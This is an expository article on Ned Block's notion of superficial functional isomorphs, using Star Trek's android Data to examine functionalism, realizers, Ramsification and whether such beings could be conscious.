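# Superficial functional isomorphs and whether they could be conscious

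## Experience, causal roles and what fills them

A superficial functional isomorph is a being whose inner states have the causes and effects that common sense ascribes to human mental states, whatever its internal makeup. The philosopher Ned Block coined the term in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (2002). His example is Lieutenant Commander Data, an android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* who goes on trial in the episode "The Measure of a Man" (1989).

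A cyberneticist named Maddox wants to take Data apart to learn how to build more androids like him. The technology that produced Data no longer exists, and Maddox does not appear to know whether he could put him back together. Data refuses and resigns his commission. Maddox answers that Data is Starfleet's property and so cannot resign. At the hearing, the officer arguing Maddox's side switches Data off. Captain Picard, defending Data, gets Maddox to name intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness as his criteria for sentience. Picard argues that Data is plainly intelligent and self-aware, then asks whether anyone present can measure consciousness. Nobody can, and the judge rules that Data may choose for himself.

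Throughout the proceedings, Data acts and answers much as a person would. Is there anything it is like to be him, or do his inner states only play the causal roles that feelings play in us? What could count as a reason for either answer?

To keep the case simple, Block ignores the ways in which the television character Data differs from people (he reasons better and has weaker emotions) and supposes that his brain consists of etched silicon chips. Pautz and Stoljar, in their *Introduction* to a volume on Block's work, explain that Block credits Data with intelligence, beliefs and desires because Block thinks the right computational and functional organization is enough for those. Block leaves open whether Data has experiences.

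A phenomenal state is a state there is something it is like to be in, such as the hurt of a burn or the look of a ripe tomato. The phrase "what it is like" comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Little can be said to define such states beyond giving examples. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block answered requests for a definition, half in jest, by borrowing Louis Armstrong's remark about jazz, that people who need to ask what it is will never find out. "Conscious" also has other uses, and Block distinguishes his from one of them by describing two people in pain, only one of whom is attending to the pain. In one ordinary sense, only that person has a conscious pain. In Block's sense both do, because both are in pain. Unconscious pain is therefore impossible in his sense, though people can have pains they are not thinking about.

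### Causal roles and realizers

Pain also has a causal role, which is its place in a pattern of causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple version. Bodily injury tends to cause pain. Pain tends to make people feel anxious, believe that something is wrong with their body and want the pain to stop. It also tends to make them wince or moan, unless a stronger desire gets in the way.

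Something in the body has to fill the role, and whatever fills it in a given being is the role's realizer in that being. Philosophers long used the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre, as their stock example of pain's realizer in humans. Block finds that example neurologically ridiculous. When he needs a physical basis for an experience, he uses one that Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed for vision, an oscillation linking the cortex and the thalamus. The argument does not depend on whether they were right.

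A role is easy to confuse with its realizer, and Block uses sleeping pills to distinguish them. A pill is dormitive if it has some property that causes sleep. Being a barbiturate is one such property, so it realizes dormitivity. Dormitivity itself is a role property, which philosophers call second-order because it is defined in terms of having other properties. They call the barbiturate's chemical property first-order. One could instead use "dormitive" for the chemical property, since that property causes sleep, but then one could no longer apply the word to the pill. Similarly, according to a functionalist, someone in pain has some property with the right causal relations to inputs, outputs and other properties.

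A realizer must go through the right sequence of events and also be disposed to respond correctly to inputs it doesn't receive. Block (1996), in *What is Functionalism?*, imagines a simple machine that receives ones and announces whether it has had an odd or an even number of them. If someone shouts "one" at a bucket of water twice, anyone can afterwards pair the water's physical configuration at each moment with a state of the machine, and the heat it exchanges with its surroundings with the machine's announcements. The bucket is still not such a machine, because in a realizer, a different input would have led to the output and next state that the machine's description requires. Data meets this requirement, since his inner states would respond to things that never happen to him as well as to things that do.

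Different things can fill the same role in different beings, which philosophers call multiple realization. A brain and an electronic calculator can both add two to a number, so adding two cannot be the same thing as an electronic state. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor used this kind of reasoning to argue against the view that pain is a brain state. If Martians or androids could be in pain without brains like ours, then being in pain is not being in one of our brain states.

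The argument needs more than a difference of material. A block of wood and a block of metal can have the same temperature, yet temperature is still a physical magnitude, because the molecules in both can have the same average kinetic energy. Block wrote in 1978 that the difficulty is finding an interesting physical property that all the possible realizers of a role share and nothing else has. He could think of no remotely plausible candidate, and held that anyone who believes there is one should sketch it. This shifts the burden of proof but does not settle the matter. It is also unclear when two physical states count as different realizers and when they are only variants of one.

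Some philosophers doubt that multiple realization ever happens in actual minds. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that supposed examples involve small differences of function. People without a left hemisphere, for instance, can learn language pretty well but have trouble with difficult constructions, so their brains fill the usual role only approximately. Block replies that the argument doesn't require an exact match. If a creature is in pain and lacks a given brain state, then pain is not that brain state, even if the creature's pain only roughly matches ours. The reply is sound, but it assumes that the creature is in pain, which is disputed in Data's case.

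"Multiple realization" can suggest that many different states could fill pain's causal role, or that pain itself could have many physical bases. Block distinguishes these claims. A state might have all the causes and effects of pain without the feeling, and Block calls such a state "ersatz". That silicon could fill pain's role therefore doesn't settle whether the android Data would have pain or ersatz pain.

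### Two divisions that cross

Functionalists and physicalists disagree about what all pains have in common. Functionalists say it is a causal role. Physicalists, in the sense in which the two views compete, say it is a physical state, such as a state of the brain. Most functionalists have accepted a weaker physicalism, on which each particular pain is a physical event but different pains can be different kinds of physical event. Functionalism does not require even this weaker view, since, as Block points out, a description of a machine by its causal roles would also fit a machine worked by an immaterial soul, as long as the soul followed the instructions.

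A different division matters more for Data, and it concerns how we could come to know what consciousness is. Deflationists hold that we can analyse consciousness in terms that do not mention experience, just by reflecting on the concept. The best-known candidate for such terms is causal role; others are representation and thought. Phenomenal realists hold that consciousness is real and that no such analysis exists. They start from the grasp each of us has of our own experience, though they allow that this grasp may be incomplete or mistaken. They can accept a scientific reduction of consciousness, like the reduction of water to H2O, but they deny that the meaning of our words already contains the answer.

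The two divisions cut across each other. David Lewis was a deflationist who analysed the word "pain" as standing for whatever state fills a certain causal role, which made him a functionalist about what it is to have pain. But he also thought that a brain state fills that role in humans, so he was a physicalist about the scientific nature of human pain. Some phenomenal realists expect science to identify experience with a biological state, and Block leans this way. Others are psychofunctionalists, who expect science to identify experience with a role property that only a developed psychology can describe. Dualists, who hold that experience is not physical at all, can be phenomenal realists too. Knowing that someone is a functionalist therefore does not tell us whether they will think Data is conscious. If they think causal roles known to common sense exhaust the concept of pain, they can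 say he feels pain once they know how his states are connected. If their functionalism is a hypothesis about what science will find, they have to wait for the science, which may pick out roles that Data's states do not play.

Phenomenal realists hold that consciousness is real and has no a priori analysis. They therefore take seriously the possibility that a person could know every functional fact about a being, and everything it represents and thinks, without knowing whether it is conscious. Deflationists tend to dismiss this possibility.

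### Naturalism and the Hard Problem

Most phenomenal realists in the recent literature are also naturalists. Naturalism, in Block's sense, is the view that we should presume consciousness has a scientific nature unless we find reason to think otherwise. The relevant sciences are physics, chemistry, biology, the theory of computation and the parts of psychology that do not explicitly involve consciousness. He excludes the rest of psychology because otherwise the scientific nature of consciousness could turn out to be consciousness, which would make the view trivial. He calls all of this "physical" for short, using the word more broadly than in the dispute between physicalists and functionalists, so a psychofunctionalist can be a naturalist.

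Block thinks there is impressive indirect evidence that consciousness is physical but only slight direct evidence, so his naturalist holds physicalism as a default and could give it up. A naturalist also presumes that if two beings have the same kind of experience, they have something physical in common that accounts for it. There are plenty of candidates for what two human beings share, but it is much less clear where to look for something shared by a human being and Data.

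The Hard Problem of consciousness, which arises even for a single human brain, is to explain why the neural basis of an experience is the basis of that experience rather than of another or none. T. H. Huxley thought the rise of consciousness from irritated nervous tissue as unaccountable as the appearance of the djinn when Aladdin rubs his lamp. One reply is that the question rests on a mistake. If an experience is a certain oscillation in the brain, asking why the two go together is like asking why water goes with H2O, and nobody can explain why a thing is itself. Block accepts this as far as it goes, but we understand how two such different descriptions can pick out one thing in the case of water, and we do not in the case of experience. He compares us to physicists before Einstein, who could not have understood how "mass" and "energy" might be two ways of thinking about one thing. The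 Hard Problem could trouble someone who had never conceived of another person, whereas what Block calls the Harder Problem concerns what we could know about the experience of a being like Data.

### Where the notion came from

Functionalism developed in the 1960s and 1970s, partly to fix problems with behaviourism. Logical behaviourists held that "Henry has a toothache" means that Henry is disposed to moan and rub his jaw. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics replied that a skilled actor can have this disposition without the pain, and that someone in pain can suppress it if they have a strong enough motive. Because what people do depends on what else they believe and want, functionalists allowed mental states to cause one another. Putnam and Fodor arrived at functionalism by modelling mental states on the states of a computer program. Lewis and David Armstrong arrived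 at it by analysing everyday mental words, building on work by J. J. C. Smart, while Wilfrid Sellars developed a version from Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word lies in its use.

The idea that a pattern of causes makes a state mental raised the question of whether beings could share that pattern but differ in experience. In 1972 Block and Fodor argued that two people could coherently have inverted colour experiences, so that one sees red where the other sees green, and yet be functionally exactly alike. In 1978 Block distinguished grades of likeness. A being that matches us in everything a scientific psychology would describe also matches us in the causal relations known to common sense, and a being that matches us in those relations also behaves as we do. Neither implication holds in reverse. The paper's best-known examples are human-looking bodies whose "brains" are crowds of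 people following instructions. Block used them to cast doubt on functionalism.

By 1997 Block was presenting early versions of the paper on Commander Data. He kept the middle grade of likeness, a match in what common sense knows about the mind, but imagined a system made of silicon instead of crowds of people. He also changed his target to people who already reject the armchair analysis of experience but still presume that experience is physical. Block asks what grounds they could ever have for an opinion about whether Data is conscious.

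## What makes a being a superficial functional isomorph

A being is a superficial functional isomorph of us if it has a state, input or output corresponding to each of our mental states, inputs and outputs, and if these are causally related to each other in the ways that folk psychology specifies for ours. Folk psychology is the set of common-sense beliefs about what causes mental states and what they cause. Inputs are what happens to the body and the senses, and outputs are what the body does.

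We can write the pairing as a function f, where f(pain) is the isomorph's counterpart to pain. According to common sense, a burn causes pain, and pain together with the belief that someone is near enough to help causes a call for help. In an isomorph, then, f(burn) must cause f(pain), and f(pain) together with f(belief) must cause f(call). For Data, f(burn) is damage to his artificial skin and f(call) is the same sounds we would make. The definition requires of f(pain) only that it come between these two and connect in the right way with his other states.

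Only the inputs and outputs in this pattern are familiar things. Block, in *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, describes functional accounts of the mind as structures "tacked down to reality only at the inputs and outputs". The definition does not specify how alike the corresponding inputs and outputs have to be, but this hardly matters for Data, who has a humanlike body. In a later statement of the definition, which Pautz and Stoljar quote, Block adds that Data will behave just as we do as far as common sense can tell. A psychologist who timed Data's responses might still notice a difference.

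The definition does not mention experience. Someone who agrees that Data is a superficial isomorph can still hold that he feels pain, that he feels nothing, or that the question has no answer. A deflationist who analyses pain by its causal role needs that analysis as well as the definition to conclude that Data feels pain.

### "Mental states" or "states"

Block's 2002 wording was less neutral than this. He wrote that a superficial isomorph matches us in the causal relations "among mental states, inputs, and outputs" that common sense specifies. If a being must have mental states to qualify, the definition seems to assume part of what is in dispute. This matters little for beliefs and desires, which Block grants to Data anyway. It matters more for the state that corresponds to pain, because Block counts only felt states as pain. Anyone who calls that state mental will be tempted to call it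 pain, which would make Data conscious by stipulation. Someone who denies that Data has a mind could also refuse to call him an isomorph, and the question of whether superficial isomorphs could be conscious would then not apply to him.

A definition can avoid this problem by using "mental" only for our states and calling the being's simply "states". The later statement does this inconsistently. As Pautz and Stoljar quote it, it first refers to "[its] states", where the bracketed word is theirs, but in the next sentence to Data's "mental states". A functional definition doesn't need the word "mental", because it refers to states by their causes and effects. Elsewhere Block speaks of Data's "functional analogs" of our conscious states. He is also careful in describing outputs. When he imagines Data answering his accusers in court, he writes that Data could say the words "or to be neutral, produce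 the noise".

### What "merely" adds

A superficial isomorph can also resemble us in other ways, as your neighbour does. To exclude such cases, Block defines a merely superficial isomorph as one that matches us only in folk psychology and in whatever that match entails by logic or by the laws of nature.

Everybody knows that pain makes people moan in certain circumstances, which we can recognise although nobody has stated them exactly. The isomorph's counterpart of pain must therefore make it moan in those circumstances. According to the Weber-Fechner law, the smallest change in a stimulus that a person can notice grows with the strength of the stimulus. For example, someone carrying a heavy bag needs a larger added weight to notice a difference than someone carrying a light one. Block treats this law as a scientific discovery rather than part of common sense, so a merely superficial isomorph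 such as Data need not obey it and might notice the same few grams whatever he was carrying.

"Nothing more" can't be taken quite literally, since Data has a weight and a temperature, as we do. Block therefore further stipulates which similarities to exclude.

Data and we share no unitary physical property that could be the basis of a shared experience. A unitary property is one that isn't patched together from unrelated alternatives. Block is more cautious, writing that we have no reason to suppose there is such a property, because Data matches us only superficially, and that we can imagine a stage of science at which we had good grounds for denying it. He cannot also exclude patched-together properties, because Data and we automatically share the property of having either our realizer or his.

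The mechanisms behind Data's counterparts of conscious states also share nothing with our brain mechanisms except what both share with plainly mindless inorganic things such as toasters. All of them may be made of molecules, for example. Block explains this condition by imagining an isomorph whose counterpart of pain is the neural state that, in us, regulates the pituitary gland without any feeling. This would weaken the case for thinking that the isomorph felt pain, though it would not prove that it felt nothing, since the same state might do something different in different surroundings. Ruling out every such overlap removes this kind of evidence against Data's being conscious, along with some possible evidence for it. If human experience turned out to depend on certain oscillations, an android whose silicon chips oscillated in the same way would not fit Block's description, so a silicon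 brain is not enough to make a being like Data.

Data has no part that is itself a functional isomorph of us and whose activities are crucial to maintaining the organization of the whole. This condition, which Block takes from Putnam, excludes the bodies controlled by crowds of people in Block's 1978 paper. It would not exclude Data if a person were asleep inside his chest, because that person's activities would not be crucial to his organization.

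Block offers to add a condition to exclude any other realization that would count against Data's being conscious, whether on reflection or given a theory of human consciousness. The description of Data is therefore open-ended. That is legitimate in a thought experiment, but it means that a conclusion about Data does not automatically apply to every being with a brain of chips.

### Other duplicates

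In 1981 Block described an imaginary duplicate that shares less with us than Data does, which Frank Jackson later named Blockhead. Its programmers record a vast number of sensible conversations. When an interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the interrogator then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. If the programmers have done their work properly, the machine answers sensibly whatever the interrogator types, but Block thinks it is no more intelligent than a toaster.

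Block was arguing against a definition of intelligence, inspired by Alan Turing, on which a being is intelligent if a judge could not tell it apart from an intelligent one in a test of a set length. Later, influenced by the philosopher Stephen White, he used the example against any theory on which beings with the same dispositions to behave must have the same psychology.

Blockhead is not a superficial isomorph, because folk psychology also specifies how mental states affect one another. For example, the beliefs that A and that if A then B tend to cause the belief that B. Blockhead has no states that interact in this way. *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, a set of lecture notes, points out that a thinker's states at one moment generate the states at the next, but the sentences stored in such a machine do not generate later ones. A functionalist who relies on common sense can therefore agree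 with Block that Blockhead has no intelligence.

In *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (National Humanities Center, 2009), William Lycan describes a lifelike android called Harry, whose range of behaviour equals that of a rather talented American adult of the late twentieth century. Lycan then asks us to suppose that Harry's internal functional organization is also very like ours. "Very like" could mean a match in what common sense knows about the mind or in what a finished psychology would describe, and theories differ over which match would give Harry experiences.

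| Being | What it shares with us | Which theory it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural duplicate, such as Blockhead in typed conversation | Dispositions to behave | Behaviourism, on which sameness of behavioural dispositions guarantees sameness of mind |
| Superficial isomorph | The causal relations that folk psychology specifies | Functionalism based on common sense, including superficialism, on which consciousness is in fact this shared organization |
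| Psychofunctional isomorph | All the causal relations that a complete scientific psychology would specify | Psychofunctionalism |
| Neurobiological duplicate | The biology of the brain, though perhaps not its microphysics | Biological theories of consciousness |
| Full physical duplicate | Every physical property | Physicalism |

In each test, the theory on the right is false if a being of the kind on the left could lack the mental feature that the theory ascribes to it. It is therefore important to specify the kind of duplicate. Ian Phillips, in a review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness* (2020), complains that Michael Tye does not do this when he argues that a body run by a crowd of people feels nothing. If the crowd matches us only in what folk psychology specifies, a psychofunctionalist can agree with Tye that it feels nothing.

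Philosophers also use the word "zombie" for two different beings in the table. Block uses it for a functional isomorph of us that has no experiences. David Chalmers made familiar the other use, in which a zombie is a full physical duplicate of a person that has no experiences. A physicalist can accept that Block's kind of zombie is possible, because it differs from us physically and that difference may explain why it has no experiences. But if the other kind is possible, physicalism is false. Block adds that taking his kind of zombie seriously is not scepticism about other minds, provided nobody claims that we are the zombies.

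### An octopus, a newborn and a paralysed patient

An octopus is not a superficial isomorph of us. An injury may well put it into a state that makes it pull away, but it doesn't ask for a doctor or wonder whether the wound will leave a scar, and folk psychology connects pain with many such responses. It doesn't follow that an octopus feels nothing. Block mentions the octopus as a real creature that raises the same difficulty as Data in a more complicated form, since it differs from us both physically and functionally. Bats, Nagel's example, are the opposite of Data, because they differ from us functionally but share our mammalian physical basis of sensation.

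Newborn babies also fail to match the pattern of an adult mind. Brian McLaughlin, responding to Block, pointed out that we are happy to say that babies are conscious because we have independent evidence that they share the relevant physical properties with us. It seems better to take an ordinary adult as the standard and accept that newborns fall outside it than to widen the definition to include them. We do have plenty of common-sense beliefs about babies, for instance that hungry ones cry, but if "us" included babies, it would cover people whose states have quite different causes and effects, and there would no longer be one pattern for an isomorph to match.

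If the definition requires actual outputs, it excludes a patient with total locked-in syndrome, who cannot move at all and so has no states that cause outward behaviour. This seems the wrong result, because the patient's mind may be intact. Phillips notes that much of the inner pattern can remain. For example, pain that a paralysed person can do nothing about may have wide-ranging and traumatic effects on the rest of their mind.

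Sydney Shoemaker suggested a way around this problem, and Block has endorsed it. It starts with a functional description of someone "paradigmatically embodied", such as an ordinary adult. Another individual is in the same mental condition if whatever realizes its mental life could become part of an individual of that kind without any change in its internal structure or in the relations among its states. The locked-in patient qualifies if their brain, just as it is, could control a working body. Block stresses that whether it could is an empirical matter.

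Shoemaker's proposal does not help with another of McLaughlin's examples, a paralysed patient with Alzheimer's disease. The disease has disrupted the relations among the patient's inner states, and a new body would not restore them. We are still confident that such a patient has sensory experiences. A being can therefore be conscious without being a superficial isomorph, although this leaves open whether every superficial isomorph is conscious.

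### How much common sense knows

Block asks what we should include among the common-sense facts about the mind but leaves the question open. The answer determines the grain of the isomorphism, or how closely a being must match us to count as a superficial functional isomorph.

Suppose common sense about the mind consisted only of the claims that injury causes pain and that pain causes moaning. A device with a damage sensor, a couple of internal switches and a loudspeaker would then be a superficial functional isomorph of us, and few people would see that as much reason to think it had feelings. But common sense includes much more. For example, most people can say whether red is closer to purple than blue is to yellow. We answer by drawing on a complex ordering of colours by similarity, and Block infers that Data must have an internal ordering with the same structure. He thinks this gives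 phenomenal realists a positive reason to take Data's consciousness seriously, one that is easy to miss if we think of Data as something that says "ouch" when we stick a pin in him.

The likeness between Data and us may go deeper still. People can notice without any apparatus that some colours look both red and yellow but none looks both red and green, and that an afterimage has the complementary colour to whatever caused it. Such observations led to the opponent-process theory of colour vision in the nineteenth century. The resulting basic account has two stages, in which three types of receptor feed two channels that set colours against each other. Researchers arrived at this account from behavioural evidence before they knew the physiology. If these observations belong to common sense, we have some reason to think that Data's colour vision shares this abstract structure with ours, whatever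 his chips are like.

Even the Weber-Fechner law is less clearly outside common sense than Block suggests. Anyone who has lit a candle at midnight and at noon knows roughly that a small addition is harder to notice against a strong background, and Block says little more than this when he states the law. It would be safer to say that common sense lacks the exact mathematical relation. Commander Data would then have to obey the rough version but could depart from the exact one.

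Common sense also changes as discoveries become widely known, so a being could count as an isomorph in one century and not in the next without itself changing. It may not be uniform at any one time either. Block has cited evidence that colour preferences vary radically between cultures, which he considers a problem for functionalists who analyse mental words by what everyone knows. Common sense can also be wrong about us. Some people with brain damage, for example, sincerely deny that one side of their body is paralysed, which would surprise anyone who thought people always knew such things about themselves. In such cases, an isomorph should presumably match what we are actually like.

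These uncertainties are only a limited problem for the question about Data. Wherever we set the limits of common sense psychology, as long as they fall short of a complete scientific psychology, we can ask whether a being that matches us only within those limits could be conscious. But the more we include in common sense, the more such a being shares with us, and the less apt a comparison with a toaster becomes. Block allows that perhaps we should give up the notions of folk psychology and of a superficial isomorph.

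Martine Nida-Rümelin pointed out in response to Block that a match in folk psychology entails a vast number of other shared properties, perhaps infinitely many, some by logic and some by the laws of nature. Data shares all of them with us, however different his brain is, and each is a candidate for what consciousness is. Block replies that we can dismiss some of them, such as having complex inputs and outputs, because mindless computers have them too. He concedes that others may be harder to dismiss and that a full treatment would have to sort them. One that might be harder to dismiss is the ability to use what one sees, hears and remembers together in making a single decision. Anything that matches us in folk psychology presumably has this ability, while an ordinary computer arguably has it to a far lesser degree, if at all.

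Nida-Rümelin's point also bears on whether a being like Data could exist. If an undiscovered law of nature required every system with our folk-psychological organization to have a certain deep physical property, and that property could be the basis of experience, Data would have it too. Nobody could then build Data as Block describes him, because Block stipulates that Data shares no such basis with us. Block claims that we have no reason to believe in such a law, but he does not claim to know that there is none.

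## How mental words are defined by causal role

Common-sense beliefs about pain refer to other mental states, so defining "pain" by its causes and effects could be circular. Pain causes worry, for example, and a definition of worry would have to mention pain. David Lewis solved this by defining all the mental words at once. He adapted a technique that F. P. Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, had devised in the 1920s for restating a scientific theory without its special vocabulary. Philosophers now call the technique Ramsification.

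Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, introduces the method with a detective story. A detective tells the company in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z the lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. His listeners have never heard these names and he doesn't explain them, but they understand him because X is whoever did the things he ascribes to X. His story would have meant almost the same if he had begun it with "There are three people such that". If the listeners then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard respectively did the things ascribed to X, Y and Z, and that no other three people did, they must conclude that X is Plum.

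Lewis had set out the general method in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). A new theory contains new words that its readers do not yet understand and old words that they do. The old words need not stand for things we can observe, and they can include "because" and "causes". To define the new words, we replace each with a variable and describe what the variable stands for by its place in the whole theory. Lewis proposed treating common-sense psychology as a theory of this kind. Its new words are mental terms such as "pain" and "belief", and its old words describe stimuli and bodily movements. Nobody introduced "pain" in this way, but Lewis claims that the word means what it would have meant if somebody had.

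### A theory of pain in four clauses

Suppose common sense included only four claims about pain and worry: bodily damage causes pain, pain causes worry, pain causes groaning, and worry causes a wrinkled brow. We want to define "pain" and "worry" using the ordinary meanings of "damage", "groaning", "wrinkled brow" and "causes".

We begin by writing X₁ for pain and X₂ for worry. With b for the being in question, the theory becomes a condition, F:

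F(b, X₁, X₂): damage puts b into X₁; X₁ puts b into X₂; X₁ makes b groan; X₂ makes b wrinkle its brow.

F is not yet true or false, because X₁ and X₂ do not stand for anything in particular. Putting "there are" in front of it produces the Ramsey sentence. In logicians' notation, where ∃ means "there is", it is:

∃X₁ ∃X₂ F(b, X₁, X₂)

This is true of b if b has any two states, of whatever sort, that connect in these ways with damage, groaning, the brow and each other. It contains no mental words, and it can be true of someone who is not in pain at the moment. To define being in pain, we add that b is in the first of the two states:

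b is in pain if and only if ∃X₁ ∃X₂ [F(b, X₁, X₂) and b is in X₁].

The definition of being worried is the same except that it ends "b is in X₂". Neither definition has "pain" or "worry" on its right-hand side, so they are no longer circular.

We can now fill in the variables for a human and for Data. Let B₁ and B₂ be two states of the human's brain, and let C₁ and C₂ be two states of Data's chips.

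| Clause | Human being | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Damage causes X₁ | A cut in the skin causes B₁ | A cut in the artificial skin causes C₁ |
| X₁ causes X₂ | B₁ causes B₂ | C₁ causes C₂ |
| X₁ causes groaning | B₁ makes the person groan | C₁ makes Data produce the same sound |
| X₂ causes a wrinkled brow | B₂ tightens the forehead muscles | C₂ moves the artificial forehead |

Every clause is true in both columns, so both beings satisfy the Ramsey sentence, and by the definition Data is in pain whenever he is in C₁. The order of the states matters. If B₂ were X₁ and B₁ were X₂, the third clause would be false, because B₂ does not make anyone groan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, functionalists require that only one family of states satisfy the definitions in each individual, although the family may differ between individuals.

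C₁ is what we earlier called f(pain), the isomorph's counterpart to pain. Being a superficial functional isomorph therefore amounts to satisfying the Ramsey sentence of folk psychology as a whole, provided we read the old words broadly enough for a cut in artificial skin to count as damage.

Suppose psychologists find that something like the Weber-Fechner law holds for pain, so that the more damage someone already has, the more additional damage it takes to make the pain noticeably worse. We can add this to the theory as a fifth clause about X₁. Suppose also that B₁ satisfies this clause but C₁ doesn't, because C₁ grows stronger by the same amount with every equal addition of damage. If no other pair of Data's states satisfies all five clauses, the longer Ramsey sentence is false of him, although nothing inside him has changed and the shorter one is still true. A psychofunctional isomorph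 is a being that satisfies the Ramsey sentence of a complete scientific psychology.

A mental word may still apply when something only nearly fits the causal role that defines it. Lewis imagines that his detective has made one small mistake and put Y in the attic at 11:17 instead of 11:37. The story is then true of nobody, but it still seems to be about Plum, Peacock and Mustard. Lewis says the names stand for whoever comes nearest to fitting the story, provided they come near enough and nobody else comes equally near. Common sense is presumably wrong about the mind in places, so human beings may only nearly fit it too. By the same standard, mental words could apply to an android that broke a single law of scientific psychology, but hardly to one that broke most of them.

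If nothing comes close to fitting a theory, its terms name nothing. One example is "phlogiston", which eighteenth-century chemists used for a substance they thought burning things gave off. On Lewis's account, "pain" would also name nothing if common-sense psychology turned out to be badly wrong. Someone with a burnt hand may find this hard to accept, since they seem to know that they are in pain no matter how wrong the theory is.

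To build the theory itself, Lewis collects the platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and movements affect one another, and adds those that classify states, such as that toothache is a kind of pain. He includes only common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Most people would agree, if asked, that no colour looks both red and green, but many have never thought about it, so by Lewis's test it may not belong to folk psychology. Data would then not have to match us in that respect.

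### The role or whatever fills it

The formula gives the conditions for being in pain but doesn't settle what the noun "pain" names. The noun could name the role property, which Data shares with us, or the realizer, which is B₁ in humans and C₁ in Data.

David's *Kim's Functionalism* (1997) calls the view that pain is the role property "hard-core functionalism." Lewis instead identified pain with the realizer, the state that fills the role, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, he called his view an identity theory. Lewis's *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966) explains the reasoning by analogy with a lock. Being unlocked is, by definition, the state that typically makes a lock open when someone gently pulls it. In some locks, the alignment of certain slots does this, so in those locks that alignment is the state of being unlocked. Similarly, pain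 is by definition the state that fills a certain causal role. If physiologists find that a certain neural state fills that role, it follows that pain is that neural state. Other identity theorists had presented this last step as a choice scientists make for the sake of simplicity, but Lewis thought it was a deduction.

Data is a problem for this reading. In his 1970 paper Lewis argued that if two different sets of things fit a theory, its new words name nothing. His 1972 paper compares such words to "the moon of Mars", which names nothing because Mars has two moons. Brain states and chip states both fit folk psychology, so if Data existed, "pain" would name nothing in him or in us. Lewis can avoid this by letting the word name different things in different cases. In a footnote to the 1972 paper he allows that the identification of a mental state with a neural state might hold only for a given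 species, or even for a given person.

Jaegwon Kim took this idea further. As David presents his view, there is no general property of pain. Human pain, dog pain and Martian pain are each a physical state, and all they have in common is that our concept of pain applies to them. David compares pain to jade. The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and one can say either that jade is a third kind of thing that both minerals realize or that there are just two minerals and one concept. If Kim is right, "Data is in pain" could be true even though Data shares no general property of pain with us.

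Bealer (1997) objects to such views in *Self-Consciousness*. If I am aware that I am in pain, and a creature of another species is aware that it is in pain, we can each infer that something is in pain, and we agree. We would not agree if I were thinking of a human brain state and the creature were thinking of a state peculiar to its species. Someone who favours the realizer reading can reply that "is in pain" expresses the role property even though "pain" names the realizer. People can likewise agree that two locks are unlocked without knowing that the locks work differently. Data then has the role property but not the realizer, and it is a further question which of the two, if either, goes with the feeling of pain.

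### Mad pain and Martian pain

In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), Lewis described two characters he wanted a theory of pain to accommodate. The madman feels pain as we do, but his pain has strange causes and effects. It comes on when he exercises moderately on an empty stomach, turns his mind to mathematics, and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers. He doesn't want to be rid of it. The Martian's pain has the usual causes and effects, but he has a hydraulic mind with nothing like neurons. When someone pinches him, small cavities in his feet fill with fluid.

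The definition above covers the Martian, who has a state with the causes and effects of pain, but excludes the madman, who has no such state. A theory that identified pain with a human brain state would include the madman but exclude the Martian. To include both, Lewis proposed that someone is in pain if they are in the state that fills the role of pain in the appropriate population. The madman is in the state that fills the role in human beings generally, though not in him, and the Martian is in the state that fills it in Martians.

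Lewis thought there was some reason to choose us as the population, since the concept is ours. The population should also include the individual, who preferably should not be exceptional in it, and it should be a natural kind, such as a species. These considerations can conflict, but for Data, most of them favour a population of androids like him, even if he is its only member. C₁ fills the role there, so on Lewis's account, Data is in pain when he is in C₁. Lewis also held that pain is a feeling, so a theory of what makes a state pain is already a theory of what it is like to be in that state.

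Lewis's version implies that one of two physically identical beings can be in pain while the other is not. An exact duplicate of the madman could belong to a species whose members are all built as he is. In that species, the madman's brain state typically follows exercise and helps with mathematics, so it does not fill the role of pain, and the duplicate is not in pain even though the madman is. This is hard to believe for anyone who starts from their own experience, because whether I am in pain now does not seem to depend on how other members of my species work.

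### Theories that too many things satisfy

A theory with too few clauses defines its words badly. McCullagh (2000), in *Functionalism and Self-Consciousness*, gives the example of a theory with one clause, that George sees whatever is near him. Replacing "sees" with a variable gives the claim that there is some relation R that George bears to everything near him. Nearness is itself such a relation, so the claim is true even if George is blind, and it doesn't distinguish seeing something from being near it. McCullagh uses the example only to illustrate the procedure, but it also shows why the procedure needs a rich theory.

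Adding causation to the clause helps. Suppose it requires that an object's being near George causes him to bear R to it. Nearness no longer qualifies, because it does not cause itself. Gravity still does, since an object near George pulls on him more strongly than it would from further away. To exclude gravity, we have to add more of what we know about seeing, for instance that it stops when George shuts his eyes and that it gives him beliefs about colours.

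All this depends on "causes" keeping its ordinary meaning. Suppose we replace it in the theory of pain with a variable, K, that can stand for any relation. The theory is then true if there are two things, X₁ and X₂, and a relation K such that damage bears K to X₁, X₁ bears K to X₂ and to groaning, and X₂ bears K to the wrinkling of a brow. We can make it true by letting X₁ be the Moon, X₂ be the number seven, and K hold between only these pairs. A theory with a thousand consistent clauses would be no harder to satisfy, provided there were enough things to assign to its variables. With the ordinary meaning of "causes", the Moon cannot be X₁, because damage to someone's body does not cause the Moon.

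Lewis addressed a related worry in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*. The philosopher John Winnie had proved that a scientific theory always has more than one realization. Lewis accepted the proof but pointed out that Winnie lets some of the old words change their meaning when they apply to the new things the theory introduces. Lewis saw no reason to allow this, so on his approach "causes" means the same in "the knife caused the pain" as in "the knife caused the cut".

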